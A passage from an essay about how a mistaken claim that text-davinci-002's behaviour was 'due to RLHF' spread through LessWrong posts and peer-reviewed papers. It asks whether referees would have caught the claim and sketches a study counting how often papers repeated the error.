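However, a referee might have caught the faulty inference. Even without inside knowledge, they could have objected that comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 can't isolate one stage of training, or asked janus to take "due to RLHF" out of the title. A referee would surely also have wanted Nardo to compare models before and after training. But review doesn't always catch such claims. Lee and colleagues' reviewers let the effect through as an established fact, perhaps because they were concentrating on the theorems, which were the paper's contribution, rather than on a sentence of background.

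The fairest comparison would be with peer-reviewed papers from 2022 and 2023 that tested text-davinci-002. How many of them called it an RLHF model is unknown. Researchers relied on the same announcement until OpenAI published its model index, so some of the papers probably got this wrong.

Answering the question would be tedious but not difficult. It would mean collecting every paper and forum post from those two years that reports results for text-davinci-002, and recording what each says about the model's training. For those that got it wrong, one would also record whether and how quickly they were corrected, and how many later texts repeated the mistake. Counting papers and posts separately for the months before and after the model index would matter too, because a writer could look up the answer in December 2022 but not in June. LessWrong posts may well be corrected faster, because adding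 a notice takes minutes. But the mistake could still be repeated more often there, because comments and passing links are so easy to write.
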